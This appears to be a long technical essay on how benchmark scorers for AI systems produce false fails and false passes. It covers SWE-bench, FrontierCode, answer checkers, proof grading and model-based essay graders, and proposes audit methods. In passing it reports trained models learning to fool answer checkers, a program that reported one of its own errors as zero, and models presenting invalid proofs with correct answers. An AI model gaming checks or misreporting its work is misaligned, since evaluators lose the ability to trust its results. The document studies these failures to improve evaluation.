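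Models can sometimes pass broken tasks. A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 tasks, but the engineers' count leaves only 482 sound ones, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Low-coverage tests were the main fault in about 69 broken tasks, so at least 36 of those the model passed had a different main fault. The model may have supplied the missing detail by chance, from the surrounding code or from training data that included the project. Simply adding 30 points or removing the broken tasks from the total therefore would not correct the published score.

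Aggarwal and Hu used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, instead of new human reviews, to look for overly strict tests. Each model read a task's instructions and tests, and the researchers flagged the task if both models concluded that some reasonable correct fix would fail. This method flagged 89% of tasks whose tests human audits had found too strict, and 4% of tasks known to be sound. Both groups were clear cases, so the method's accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown. Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro.

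### Blaming the model first

Liu and colleagues recorded 28 defects in their own automated scorers while building ReviveBench, a benchmark in which AI agents either restore software that no longer runs or write engineering programs from a specification. Of these defects, 24 caused the scorers to reject correct work and two caused them to accept incorrect work. The researchers had at first blamed the model in every case but one.

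Running the reference solution through the scorer had not exposed these faults, because a reference always matches itself. Two other checks worked better. In one, the researchers solved each case by the method the instructions prescribed and measured the remaining error. Four of the scorer's tolerances were tighter than that method could achieve.

They also looked for separately written programs that agreed with each other but not with the reference. For example, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures, and the reference turned out to contain a scale factor that the instructions never defined. But such agreement is only a reason to investigate. In another case, four programs agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The code that generated the reference had repaired a self-crossing polygon before measuring it, while the grading code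 had not.

One of the false passes was a circuit with a proven error, which got full marks because the rule required passing only 90% of cases. The other was in a fluid-flow task, where a 134-line program could get full marks even though it only evaluated formulas printed in the instructions and reported one of its own errors as zero. The researchers then withdrew an earlier claim based on the models' scores on that task.

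One defect can affect many solutions or only a few, so the ratio of 24 to 2 does not mean that false fails were 12 times as common among the scores. The researchers were also probably more likely to find false fails, because they had reason to investigate when a strong model failed unexpectedly, whereas a false pass looked like the success they expected.

Before evaluating any models, Gao and colleagues tested whether their scorers would accept alternative valid solutions. They submitted five alternative designs for lightweight parts and 80 solutions made with either of two simulation programs. The scorers accepted all 85, as well as 96 randomly chosen reference solutions. But the researchers had already reviewed and repaired the tasks before the reference solutions were accepted, so that result does not show how many would have failed before the repairs.

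The same check included 42 defective submissions, and the scorers rejected all of them. But half were empty and the rest reported results without the required files, so these rejections are only weak evidence that the scorers would catch a plausible design with a serious flaw.

### False fails in training

Answer checkers have been studied most closely because their results determine what a model learns. Xu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each. Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models rechecked these answers, and both marked 87,000 of them (38.5%) as correct. The researchers checked 200 of those 87,000 by hand and disagreed with one. The 87,000 wrongly rejected answers were less than 9% of the roughly one million generated.

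Many training methods reward an answer relative to other answers to the same problem, so a model trained this way learns nothing from a problem if the checker rejects every answer. Early in one training run, Prime Verifier rejected every answer to about 50% of the problems, compared with 35% for the language models.

The remedy, also called TinyV, is a small model that rechecks only the answers Prime Verifier has rejected. Training Qwen2.5-7B with it raised the average score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% and took 6% more computing time. Nearly all of this gain came from one benchmark, which the researchers built from problems whose answers are hard to check. Scores on the other three changed by about a point or less, but the researchers scored those three with Prime Verifier, so false fails may have hidden some of the improvement.

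*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on a harder set of problems. By comparison, the model-based short-answer grader of Luong and colleagues rejected only 1.5%. In Huang and colleagues' training experiments, adding a small model to recheck rejected answers raised the trained model's average score from 55.0% to 57.3% but took about a quarter more training time. Some checkers that seemed more accurate before training gave worse results because the model being trained learned to fool them.

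Later work made false fails easier to find. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites each reference answer in ways that cannot change its meaning, so any rejection must be an error and no human has to judge it. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. The test takes little enough effort to run before every evaluation, but it covers only the kinds of rewriting that someone thought to include.

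The harm false fails do in training is less settled. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark and eventually did about as well as models trained with an accurate checker. False passes could do lasting harm, and one kind reduced performance almost to zero.

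But a model can drop a formatting mark without getting worse at mathematics. Gupta and Joshi describe a harsher version of the experiment, in which the checker rejected correct answers in English and the model learned to answer in Chinese. They also cite evidence that the natural errors of rule-based checkers slow training and lower the final result. A checker that rejects the only method a model can use to solve a hard problem could plausibly do even more damage, since the model can't easily avoid the rejection.

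### Who loses most

If a scorer wrongly rejects the same share of every system's valid solutions, stronger systems lose more points because they produce more valid solutions. At a 10% rejection rate, a system that solves 80% of the tasks loses eight percentage points, and one that solves 20% loses two.

False fails are often concentrated on hard problems, which makes the difference larger. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based grader that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of those to the easiest. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which could solve complex problems whose answers were hard to match.

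Suppose a benchmark has 70 easy tasks and 30 hard ones. The scorer rejects 1% of valid solutions to the easy tasks and 50% of valid solutions to the hard ones, and it accepts no invalid solutions from either system below.

| | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | True total | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker system | 60 | 2 | 62 | 60.4 |
| Stronger system | 70 | 25 | 95 | 81.8 |

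The stronger system's true lead of 33 points is measured as about 21. Its further progress also becomes hard to see, because each additional hard task it solves adds only half a point on average.

Novel methods are also more likely to be marked wrong, because people build scorers from solutions they already know. The further a solution departs from these, the more chances it has to violate an assumption in the tests, reference or rubric. A system that has memorized the original fix therefore has an advantage over one that works out a different fix. On public benchmarks, this advantage partly offsets the penalty on strong systems, if they also learned more about the projects in training.

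### Auditing the fails

An audit should begin with a random sample of fails, which is the only way to measure how common false fails are. Fails by the strongest systems and fails on tasks that no system passes are also worth adding, because they are likely to contain faults. Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged 85% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% had solved. The added cases need a separate count because they are not a random sample.

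Experts should review the fails blind, mixed with some passes so that they cannot infer the score. When they accept a failed solution, somebody who knows the scorer should find out why it failed. The cause suggests a repair:

| Cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| Equivalent answer in another form | Recheck rejected answers with a more flexible scorer |
| Test demands an unstated detail | State the detail in the task or stop testing for it |
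| Several valid solutions, one reference | Check the requirements instead of similarity to the reference |
| Wrong reference | Correct it from an independent derivation |
| Unusual but correct method | Test the result instead of the steps, or widen the rubric |

After a task is repaired, every system's solutions to it need new scores, including solutions that passed. Rescoring only the failed solutions would leave old false passes in place, and rescoring only one system would favour it. If the repair adds information to the instructions, the old solutions are no longer a fair test, because the systems wrote them without that information. Liu and colleagues ran the models again in such cases.

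Even if a review finds no false fails, there may be some among the answers not reviewed. Suppose experts review a random sample of 60 of the 580 fails in the running example and find that all 60 answers are wrong. If a share p of all the fails were valid, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. So, with 95% confidence, up to about 5% of the fails, or 29 of 580, may still be valid. This upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of fails reviewed.

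With an estimated 357 good solutions among the passes, those 29 solutions would put the scorer's sensitivity at about 92%, so an audit of 60 cannot establish that it is any higher. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 reviews. By the same rule, Gao and colleagues' 85 accepted alternatives are consistent with a false-fail rate as high as 3.5%, even among the kinds of alternative they tested.

The calculation also assumes that the fails are independent, so the sample should cover as many tasks as possible. A small sample can leave the rate just as uncertain when it does contain a false fail. In METR's 2026 study, maintainers found one false fail in 27, which is compatible with a rate from below 1% to nearly 20%.

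### When a looser scorer passes bad work

Aggarwal and Hu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the tests they had flagged in 108 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with instructions to remove only requirements that the task did not specify. It left the tests for 15 tasks unchanged. They then rescored 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, all from the top 30 submissions, and 61% passed. If all the patches that passed were valid, each submission would be credited with 33 to 60 more of the 500 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank.

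But many of these patches may not be valid. As a control, the researchers forced the model to loosen tests for 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. Most of those patches were for five tasks. In four of the five, the inspected patches fixed the reported case but missed a related case that the original test covered. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat the gain of 33 to 60 tasks as an upper limit. One loosened test for the code checker pylint would accept any absolute file path containing the program's name, even a wrong one.

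Whether loosening a scorer helps depends on how many solutions are good. Suppose the looser scorer passes 95% of good solutions instead of 90%, but rejects only 85% of bad ones instead of 90%. If experts would accept 400 of 1,000 solutions, it passes 20 more good solutions and 30 more bad ones. If they would accept only 100, it passes five more good ones and 45 more bad ones. General loosening therefore does the most harm on hard tasks, where few solutions are good and false fails are most common, and it is safer to fix one identified fault.

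Rereading only the rejected answers has the same risk, because a second scorer used this way can only add passes. Huang and colleagues found that more than 98% of the answers their combined checker accepted were still correct. Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues did not report how often *TinyV* accepts wrong answers.

Making a scorer stricter can cause it to reject valid answers. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project called SWE-ABS that added tests to SWE-bench Verified to catch faulty patches. Its developers inspected all 500 tasks and found that in 53 of them the new tests depended on how the reference patch happened to behave. They revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation.

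Each repair therefore needs checking against both good and bad solutions. Aggarwal and Hu required that the original faulty code still fail, and that the reference and previously successful patches still pass. Their control shows that this is not enough, because a patch can be much better than the original code and still be wrong. A stricter check would also require that the repaired scorer still reject plausible solutions that experts have rejected.

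## High scores: finding work that experts would reject

How far to trust a pass depends heavily on the base rate, as the first section explained. The next table applies the scorer from that section, which has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, to four sets of 1,000 solutions.

| Solutions experts would accept | True passes | False passes | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 720 | 20 | 97% |
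| 400 | 360 | 60 | 86% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

In every row, the scorer wrongly passes one in ten bad solutions. Harder sets contain more bad solutions and fewer good ones, so these mistakes make up a larger share of the passes. Its scores are therefore most misleading on the hardest tasks, where a system that solved nothing would still score 10%.

The calculation is shorter in odds:

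odds that a pass is right = (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × (sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity))

The second fraction is 9 for this scorer. If 5% of solutions are good, the odds that a solution is good start at 1 to 19, and a pass raises them to 9 to 19, or a 32% chance. When good solutions are this rare, catching more of them helps very little. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase that chance to only 34%, while raising specificity to 99% would increase it to 83%.

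A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks can hide a high share of false passes on the hard ones. If the first row of the table describes its easy half and the third row its hard half, experts would accept 765 of the 880 passes, or 87%, but would reject two-thirds of the passes on the hard half. The base rate also depends on the system, so a pass by a weak system deserves more suspicion than a pass by a strong one on the same task. It deserves still more if the system had many attempts.

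### Maintainers review passing code

METR's March 2026 study measured how often code that passes a benchmark's tests is good enough to merge. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Two of them maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx, and one the testing tool pytest. The patches came from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. About 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and the rest were included to check the failing results.

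The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, in a copy of the project from the time of the issue. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to something they could merge. They knew that some patches came from people but not which ones. Patches for the same issue arrived in separate waves, and the maintainers did not become harsher or more lenient in later waves.

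Maintainers also vary in what they accept. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejections probably reflected personal preferences about small details. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted rate of 50%.

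On average, the models' pass rates on the tests were 35 percentage points above their acceptance rates before this adjustment and 24 points above them after it, with a standard error of 2.7 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests, and that maintainers would have accepted about 23% of all the patches, or 33% after the adjustment. So maintainers accepted only about 40% of the passing patches, or 58% after the adjustment.

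These figures also give a rough estimate of the tests' specificity, the share of unacceptable patches they reject. If the tests never rejected an acceptable patch, then out of 1,000 attempts about 334 were acceptable, 242 were unacceptable but passed, and 424 were correctly rejected. The tests therefore rejected 424 of 666 unacceptable patches, or 64%. With the same specificity on a harder benchmark, where maintainers would accept 5% of attempts, only about 13% of the patches that passed would be acceptable.

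Some of the patches were rejected only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not properly fix the reported issue, even though they passed every test.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had functional faults. Maintainers found Claude Opus 4's patches hardly more acceptable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were in code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker in that area than Anthropic's models.

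### How firm the 24-point gap is

The adjustment is based on only 47 human patches. With a sample that small, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between 15 and 29 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accept some bad ones, the true share of acceptable AI patches is lower than the adjusted figure.

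Other features of the review could have widened or narrowed the gap. Maintainers may have recognised human patches from their own projects and accepted more of them as a result, which would make the AI patches look worse by comparison. But the researchers also told maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests, which may have made them more trusting, and asked them to ignore missing tests, a common reason for sending a patch back in real review.

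The gap is similar under a more lenient standard. When METR counted a patch as good if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met, the gap was 24 points even without any adjustment. Disagreement about finishing touches therefore can't explain most of it. The gap for any one project is less certain. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so we can't tell the effect of a strict maintainer from that of weak tests.

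The main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. The check of 31 failing patches found one false fail in 27 issues, a rate of 3.7%. Applying that rate to all the fails hardly changes the result. But the 31 patches were not a random sample, and a rate at the upper limit of nearly 20% would roughly halve the gap.

A false-fail rate above 3.7% is plausible, given how many overly strict tests OpenAI's audit found in this benchmark. More false fails would narrow the gap between the two average rates, but they wouldn't make a pass more reliable, because maintainers would still have accepted only about 40% of the passing patches.

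The evidence is weak that the gap between the pass rate and maintainers' acceptance rate is growing. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rate (standard error 5.5). When only models that led the field at release are compared, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. The exact figures are uncertain because the benchmark has few long tasks, but the estimate based on the maintainers' judgements was lower for all five models.

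METR's most important caveat is that the agents had no chance to revise. Human developers usually revise their patches after review comments, so the study compares finished human patches with first drafts by AI. METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code, and it expects better prompting to fix many of the quality problems. The study is strong evidence about what a pass meant for those models on that benchmark, with one attempt and one way of running the agents. It is much weaker evidence about teams that read each patch and ask for corrections, or about models released since September 2025.

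### From passing tests to merging

SWE-bench Verified has since lost its value as a test of the best models, partly because their training data included some of its answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 probe other models for memorized material, using up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced an original fix or task details, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. In one, the tests required an edit_only parameter that the instructions did not ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added it around version 4.1.

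An expert might be happy to merge a fix that the model remembered, so a pass of this kind isn't necessarily a false one. The score still misleads anyone using it to predict how the model would do on a new issue, and reviewing the patch would not reveal that the model had remembered the fix.

FrontierCode, the benchmark from the first section, is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge the work. Maintainers write its criteria and mark some as blockers, which a patch must meet before it can be merged. A solution that misses any blocker gets zero, and other solutions get a weighted share of the remaining points. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original faulty code, because tests that pass there have not captured the bug.

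Lu and colleagues also looked for false passes before using a task. The task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or adversarial programmer might, and an AI agent looks for further loopholes. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. The team reports 81% fewer misclassifications than SWE-Bench Pro, based on an analysis of agents' runs. METR instead had maintainers review passing patches afresh, which would still be worth doing for these tasks.

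The current version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), came out in October 2026. Its tasks have 43% more blockers than before, with more emphasis on requirements that a competent developer would infer. For instance, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. A test written only for the reported case would pass a patch that fixed only that case.

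Acceptance by a maintainer is a good standard for whether work is fit to merge, but maintainers can miss faults. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because the reviewers had found subtle errors in edge cases. An AI agent checking one task found a security hole in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the project.

Scores fell by different amounts under the new version:

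| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

SWE-2 trailed the leader by less than five points on the old version and by more than 21 on the new one. Stricter criteria may have exposed faults that the old version missed, but the tasks also became larger and more varied, and the table doesn't show how much each change contributed to the wider gap.

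In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 at 49.1%, the highest score in the company's comparison. The share of its patches that clear every blocker is at least that high and probably higher, because a patch that clears them all can still lose points for style or readability. The score is therefore not the share that maintainers would merge. Epoch AI notes that Cognition publishes the pass rate for blockers separately for version 1.1. That rate is the first place to look for how much of a model's work is fit to merge.

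### Right answers with invalid proofs

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured how often answer matching passes a solution with a bad argument. They collected 5,062 proofs by six models for 1,010 competition problems. The 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, and they marked each proof correct or incorrect without knowing which model had written it.

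The researchers used 112 problems from 2025 competitions that ask for a final answer. They kept only solutions with the right answer, letting a model try again if it got the answer wrong, and had the judges check the reasoning. This comparison therefore uses the same problems for answers and reasoning, whereas GPT-5's two scores in the first section came from different sets of problems.

| Model | Result when the proof must also be valid |
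|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Loses about 8% of its final-answer accuracy |
| o3 | Loses almost 30%; only 59.5% of its answers contain a correct proof |

The two models had similar final-answer accuracy, as did o4-mini, so answer matching would have rated them about equal. Someone using those scores to choose between the two models for work that needs sound arguments would have missed a large difference. The problem was worse on harder questions and in geometry.

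The judges also made mistakes. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, from which Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that a single judge is wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which suggests that the true losses are, if anything, larger than measured. If the judges' mistakes had instead been mostly valid proofs marked invalid, they could have accounted for much of Gemini's 8% loss, though not for o3's.

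Readers can't rely on a model's output to flag a weak proof. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the wider collection, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem. All but five of those statements came from o3, and even o3 was more likely to present a wrong proof than to state that it had no solution.

These models are from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models reach right answers by bad arguments. But the method is easy to repeat, since it needs just a set of problems with known answers and judges who read only the solutions whose final answers match the known ones.

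### Formal proofs and the choice of statement

A formal proof checker is the limiting case, because it accepts only correct proofs. Its specificity is 100%, so the formula for odds gives certainty at any base rate, and a pass is as reliable on a problem that nearly every system fails as on an easy one. The expert only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one.

In 2025, formal checking could help with few hard problems. The best formal system that Dekoninck and colleagues compared proved less than 19% of problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, while judges accepted almost 83% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary written proofs. By November 2026, Anthropic reported that its new models had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formal checking is now practical for some of the longest proofs in mathematics.

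How much work the expert has to do depends on the length of the statement and its definitions. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A mathematician can compare the formal version with that sentence in minutes, however long the proof is. The theorem on the six-dimensional sphere takes more care, because the reader must also check how the formal text defines a sphere and a complex structure. Established library definitions reduce the work, since many people have already used them.

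When a problem asks for an answer, a formal proof can pass the checker without giving one. Suppose a problem asks for all whole numbers n such that n + 1 divides n² + 1. A useful formal statement is that these numbers are exactly −3, −2, 0 and 1. A checker would also accept a one-line proof that they are exactly the whole numbers n for which n + 1 divides n² + 1, but that only repeats the question. Formal versions of Putnam problems therefore include the answer in the statement, and Dekoninck and colleagues also gave it to the models writing ordinary proofs, to keep the comparison fair.

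If an AI system writes the statement as well as the proof, the base-rate problem can return. Suppose it formalizes 1,000 hard problems and gets 950 of the statements right, but makes the other 50 much easier than intended. If it then proves 2% of the faithful statements and 60% of the easier ones, the checker accepts 19 proofs of faithful statements and 30 of easier ones. The wrong statements are only 5% of the total but account for 61% of the accepted proofs. To address this, an expert can approve each statement before anyone attempts the proof. One review then covers every later attempt, as long as nobody changes the statement.

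Reading a formal statement takes some knowledge of the language. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something different in Lean. Contradictory conditions are also a problem, because any conclusion follows from them. An expert can check for this by finding one example that satisfies all the conditions, and can check the definitions by proving a few simple facts that should hold.

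### Auditing the passes

For every other kind of scorer, experts have to review a random sample of passes. In the running example, experts accepted 51 of 60 reviewed passes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 92% for the acceptance rate. The sample should be large enough to give separate rates for easy and hard tasks, because the overall rate can hide a low rate on hard tasks. If a system passes only a few hard tasks, experts should review all of those passes. As with fails, the sample should cover many tasks, because a test with low coverage, like some in SWE-Bench Pro, can pass many solutions with the same fault.

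Here too, reviewers should not be told which solutions passed, and the sample should include some that failed. METR's maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed. A reviewer who can run the code doesn't need that reassurance.

Each rejection needs a written reason, specific enough for another expert to check. For a functional fault in code, the best reason is an input that produces the wrong result. That input can often be turned into a new test, as long as the test also accepts other valid solutions. For a proof, the best reason is the first step that does not follow. A complaint about design or style needs a second expert's opinion, and if that expert agrees, the scorer needs a new criterion instead of more tests. It also helps to record how long a repair would take, to distinguish rejected patches that only need a variable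 renamed from those that solve the wrong problem.

The audit also needs human solutions that go through the same review. Without the 47 human patches in METR's study, every rejection by a strict maintainer would have counted as a fault in the AI's work. The human solutions should address similar tasks, arrive in the same format, be unfamiliar to the reviewers and be numerous. If experts accept 51 of 60 AI solutions and 27 of 30 human ones, the difference is five percentage points with a margin of error of about 14, which is too wide to show which is better.

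Human work shows how often reviewers reject solutions that somebody had already judged good, but not how often they accept bad ones. To measure that, an organiser can plant a few solutions with known faults, such as the deliberately wrong ones that FrontierCode uses to test its criteria. If reviewers accept many of these, the true number of false passes is higher than the audit suggests.

A comparison between people and AI systems is fairest when both have had the same chance to revise. Reviewers can judge first drafts from both, or return every rejected solution with comments and score the second version. METR suggests comparing how long people and AI agents take to reach a finished patch, which would include the reviewer's time.

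## Testing a model-based grader

A test suite applies the same checks to every solution, but a model-based grader can be biased or inconsistent, much like a human examiner. It may be strict or lenient, score the same solution differently a second time, or favour work by related models. Exam boards test their examiners for such problems one at a time, and the same tests work on models.

| Property | Test | Sign of trouble |
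|---|---|---|
| Severity | Compare its average score with experts' on the same solutions | A gap much larger than the gap between two experts |
| Repeatability | Score the same solutions several times | Changes as large as the differences that matter |
| Stability | Rescore a fixed set of solutions after each model update | A shift in the average |
| Dependence on rubric and reference | Reword the rubric, or supply a faulty reference solution | Correct solutions lose marks, or the ranking changes |
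| Length and style | Compare long and short solutions that experts scored equally | The longer ones score higher |
| Self-preference | Compare its scores for related and unrelated systems with experts' | A bigger lead for the related system than experts give it |

Sunkavalli ran the fullest such audit in August 2026. It tested 12 graders from four providers, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 32B, on 2,377 student essays. Of the essays, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 were in English. Each grader scored each essay three times. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for judging them before collecting data, so the failed predictions deserve as much weight as the successful ones.

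### Severity

On the Portuguese essays, the graders' correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, too close together to be much help in choosing a grader. But the average scores from Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Llama scored essays 30 points above the human scores on average, and Claude scored them 189 points below.

Two trained raters scored each English essay, and their averages differed by at most 1% of the scale. The model-based graders' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Comparing the range across 11 graders with the gap between two raters exaggerates the difference, but Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the graders' was still 8 to 15 times the raters'.

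Harsh grading does the most harm when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 on the Portuguese essays, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite.

The remedy is to have experts score some of the essays, measure the grader's average error on them, and subtract it from every score. This reduced the graders' typical error (root mean square) from 191 points to 167 with 10 expert-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Simple arithmetic explains why the gains stop so soon. If s is the typical error that would remain after a perfect correction, then estimating the correction from n essays leaves

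remaining error = s × √(1 + 1/n)

With s at 160 points, this gives 168, 163 and 161, almost exactly the audit's results. More essays would not reduce the remaining 160 points, which come from disagreement about individual essays. Some of that disagreement is noise in the human scoring, since each Portuguese essay had only one human score.

A harsh grader may still be a good one once its scores are corrected. Based on the published figures, a perfect correction would leave Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harshest of the 12 graders, with the smallest typical error, about 153 points. Llama 3.3 70B would have the largest, about 180 points, even though its average score was among the closest to the human average.

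Even after correction, no grader was fit to decide passes on its own. Correcting Nova Lite's scores using 100 expert-scored essays cut its false fails from 56% of all essays to 10%, but raised its false passes from 1% to 16%. Shifting every score by the same amount also can't correct both ends of the scale if the grader's scores span too narrow a range, as some of these did. Fitting a straight line instead reduced the error slightly, to 154 points, but a more flexible curve raised it to 178 because 100 essays were too few to fit it.

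The correction has to be measured again for each new rubric. When Sunkavalli asked graders for one overall score instead of five separate ones on the same essays, some became harsher by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, and others became more lenient by up to 0.41.

One pre-registered prediction was that correcting for severity would change which graders agreed best with humans, as measured by weighted kappa. Sixteen pairs of graders swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, and chance alone could produce reversals of up to 0.107. The audit therefore found no evidence that severity distorts the choice between graders by this measure, though it could have detected only large distortions.

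### Repeatability

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 open-weight models score the same responses ten times each. A single score matched the most common one 70% to 80% of the time for the most consistent models, but only 40% to 50% of the time for the least consistent. The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. In 50.1% of pairs, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using a five-point scale gave a higher score to the response that GPT-4 preferred, and in another 42.5% it tied the two responses.

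Averaging several calls makes a score more stable, but it doesn't bring it closer to the experts'. Sunkavalli divided the variance of the Portuguese scores into parts:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays, including their topics | 60.2% |
| Some graders being harsher than others | 16.7% |
| Graders disagreeing about particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
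| The same grader scoring the same essay differently | 7.8% |

Averaging repeated calls reduces only the part of a grader's error that varies from call to call. Of the twelve graders, nine met the usual reliability standard of 0.80 with one call, and the other three needed two. Even with three calls averaged, the best grader's error was smaller than the difference between two trained raters on only one of the four sets of English essays.

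Much of the variation between calls comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Lowering it to zero removed 38% to 100% of the variation, depending on the grader, and changed average scores by at most nine points.

Girrbach and colleagues suggest averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If it assigns 60% to a score of 8 and 40% to a score of 7, the result is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7, or 7.6, on every run. This method avoids most ties and raised average accuracy at picking the better of two responses by up to five percentage points. It requires access to the model's probabilities, and some models assign them poorly.

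### Changes of version

A provider's update can change a grader's severity even if the prompt and the solutions stay the same. Sunkavalli's audit included five pairs of older and newer models:

| Change of model | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
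| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance could explain. Some raised scores and others lowered them, even within the Sonnet line, so the effect of one update doesn't predict the effect of the next. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between one year and the next, its average score would fall by 0.74 standard deviations even if the students' writing hadn't changed. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so changes in its software may have contributed to the shifts.

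Agreement with humans, measured by weighted kappa, also changed in four of the five cases. This contradicted another pre-registered prediction, that these shifts would change severity but not agreement. Someone who tracked only agreement would therefore often notice an update, but would not learn which way the scores had moved or by how much.

A more direct check is to keep a fixed set of solutions and rescore it with each new version of the grader. Because both versions score the same work, differences in quality between solutions cancel out. A set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the 19-point shift took about 100. Correcting each version separately against 100 human-scored essays reduced the false 133-point fall to almost zero on average, and to within 13 points of zero in 95% of trials.

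Evaluators have to start scoring a fixed set with the old grader before the update. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the audit, and anyone who had not yet scored the set with it would have had no way to link old scores to new ones.

### Rubric and prompt design

The wording of a rubric can also affect how harshly a grader scores. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese rubric, the graders stayed in nearly the same order from harshest to most lenient, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.89. Paraphrasing the English rubric gave a correlation of only 0.56, so a grader that is lenient with one wording may be harsh with another.

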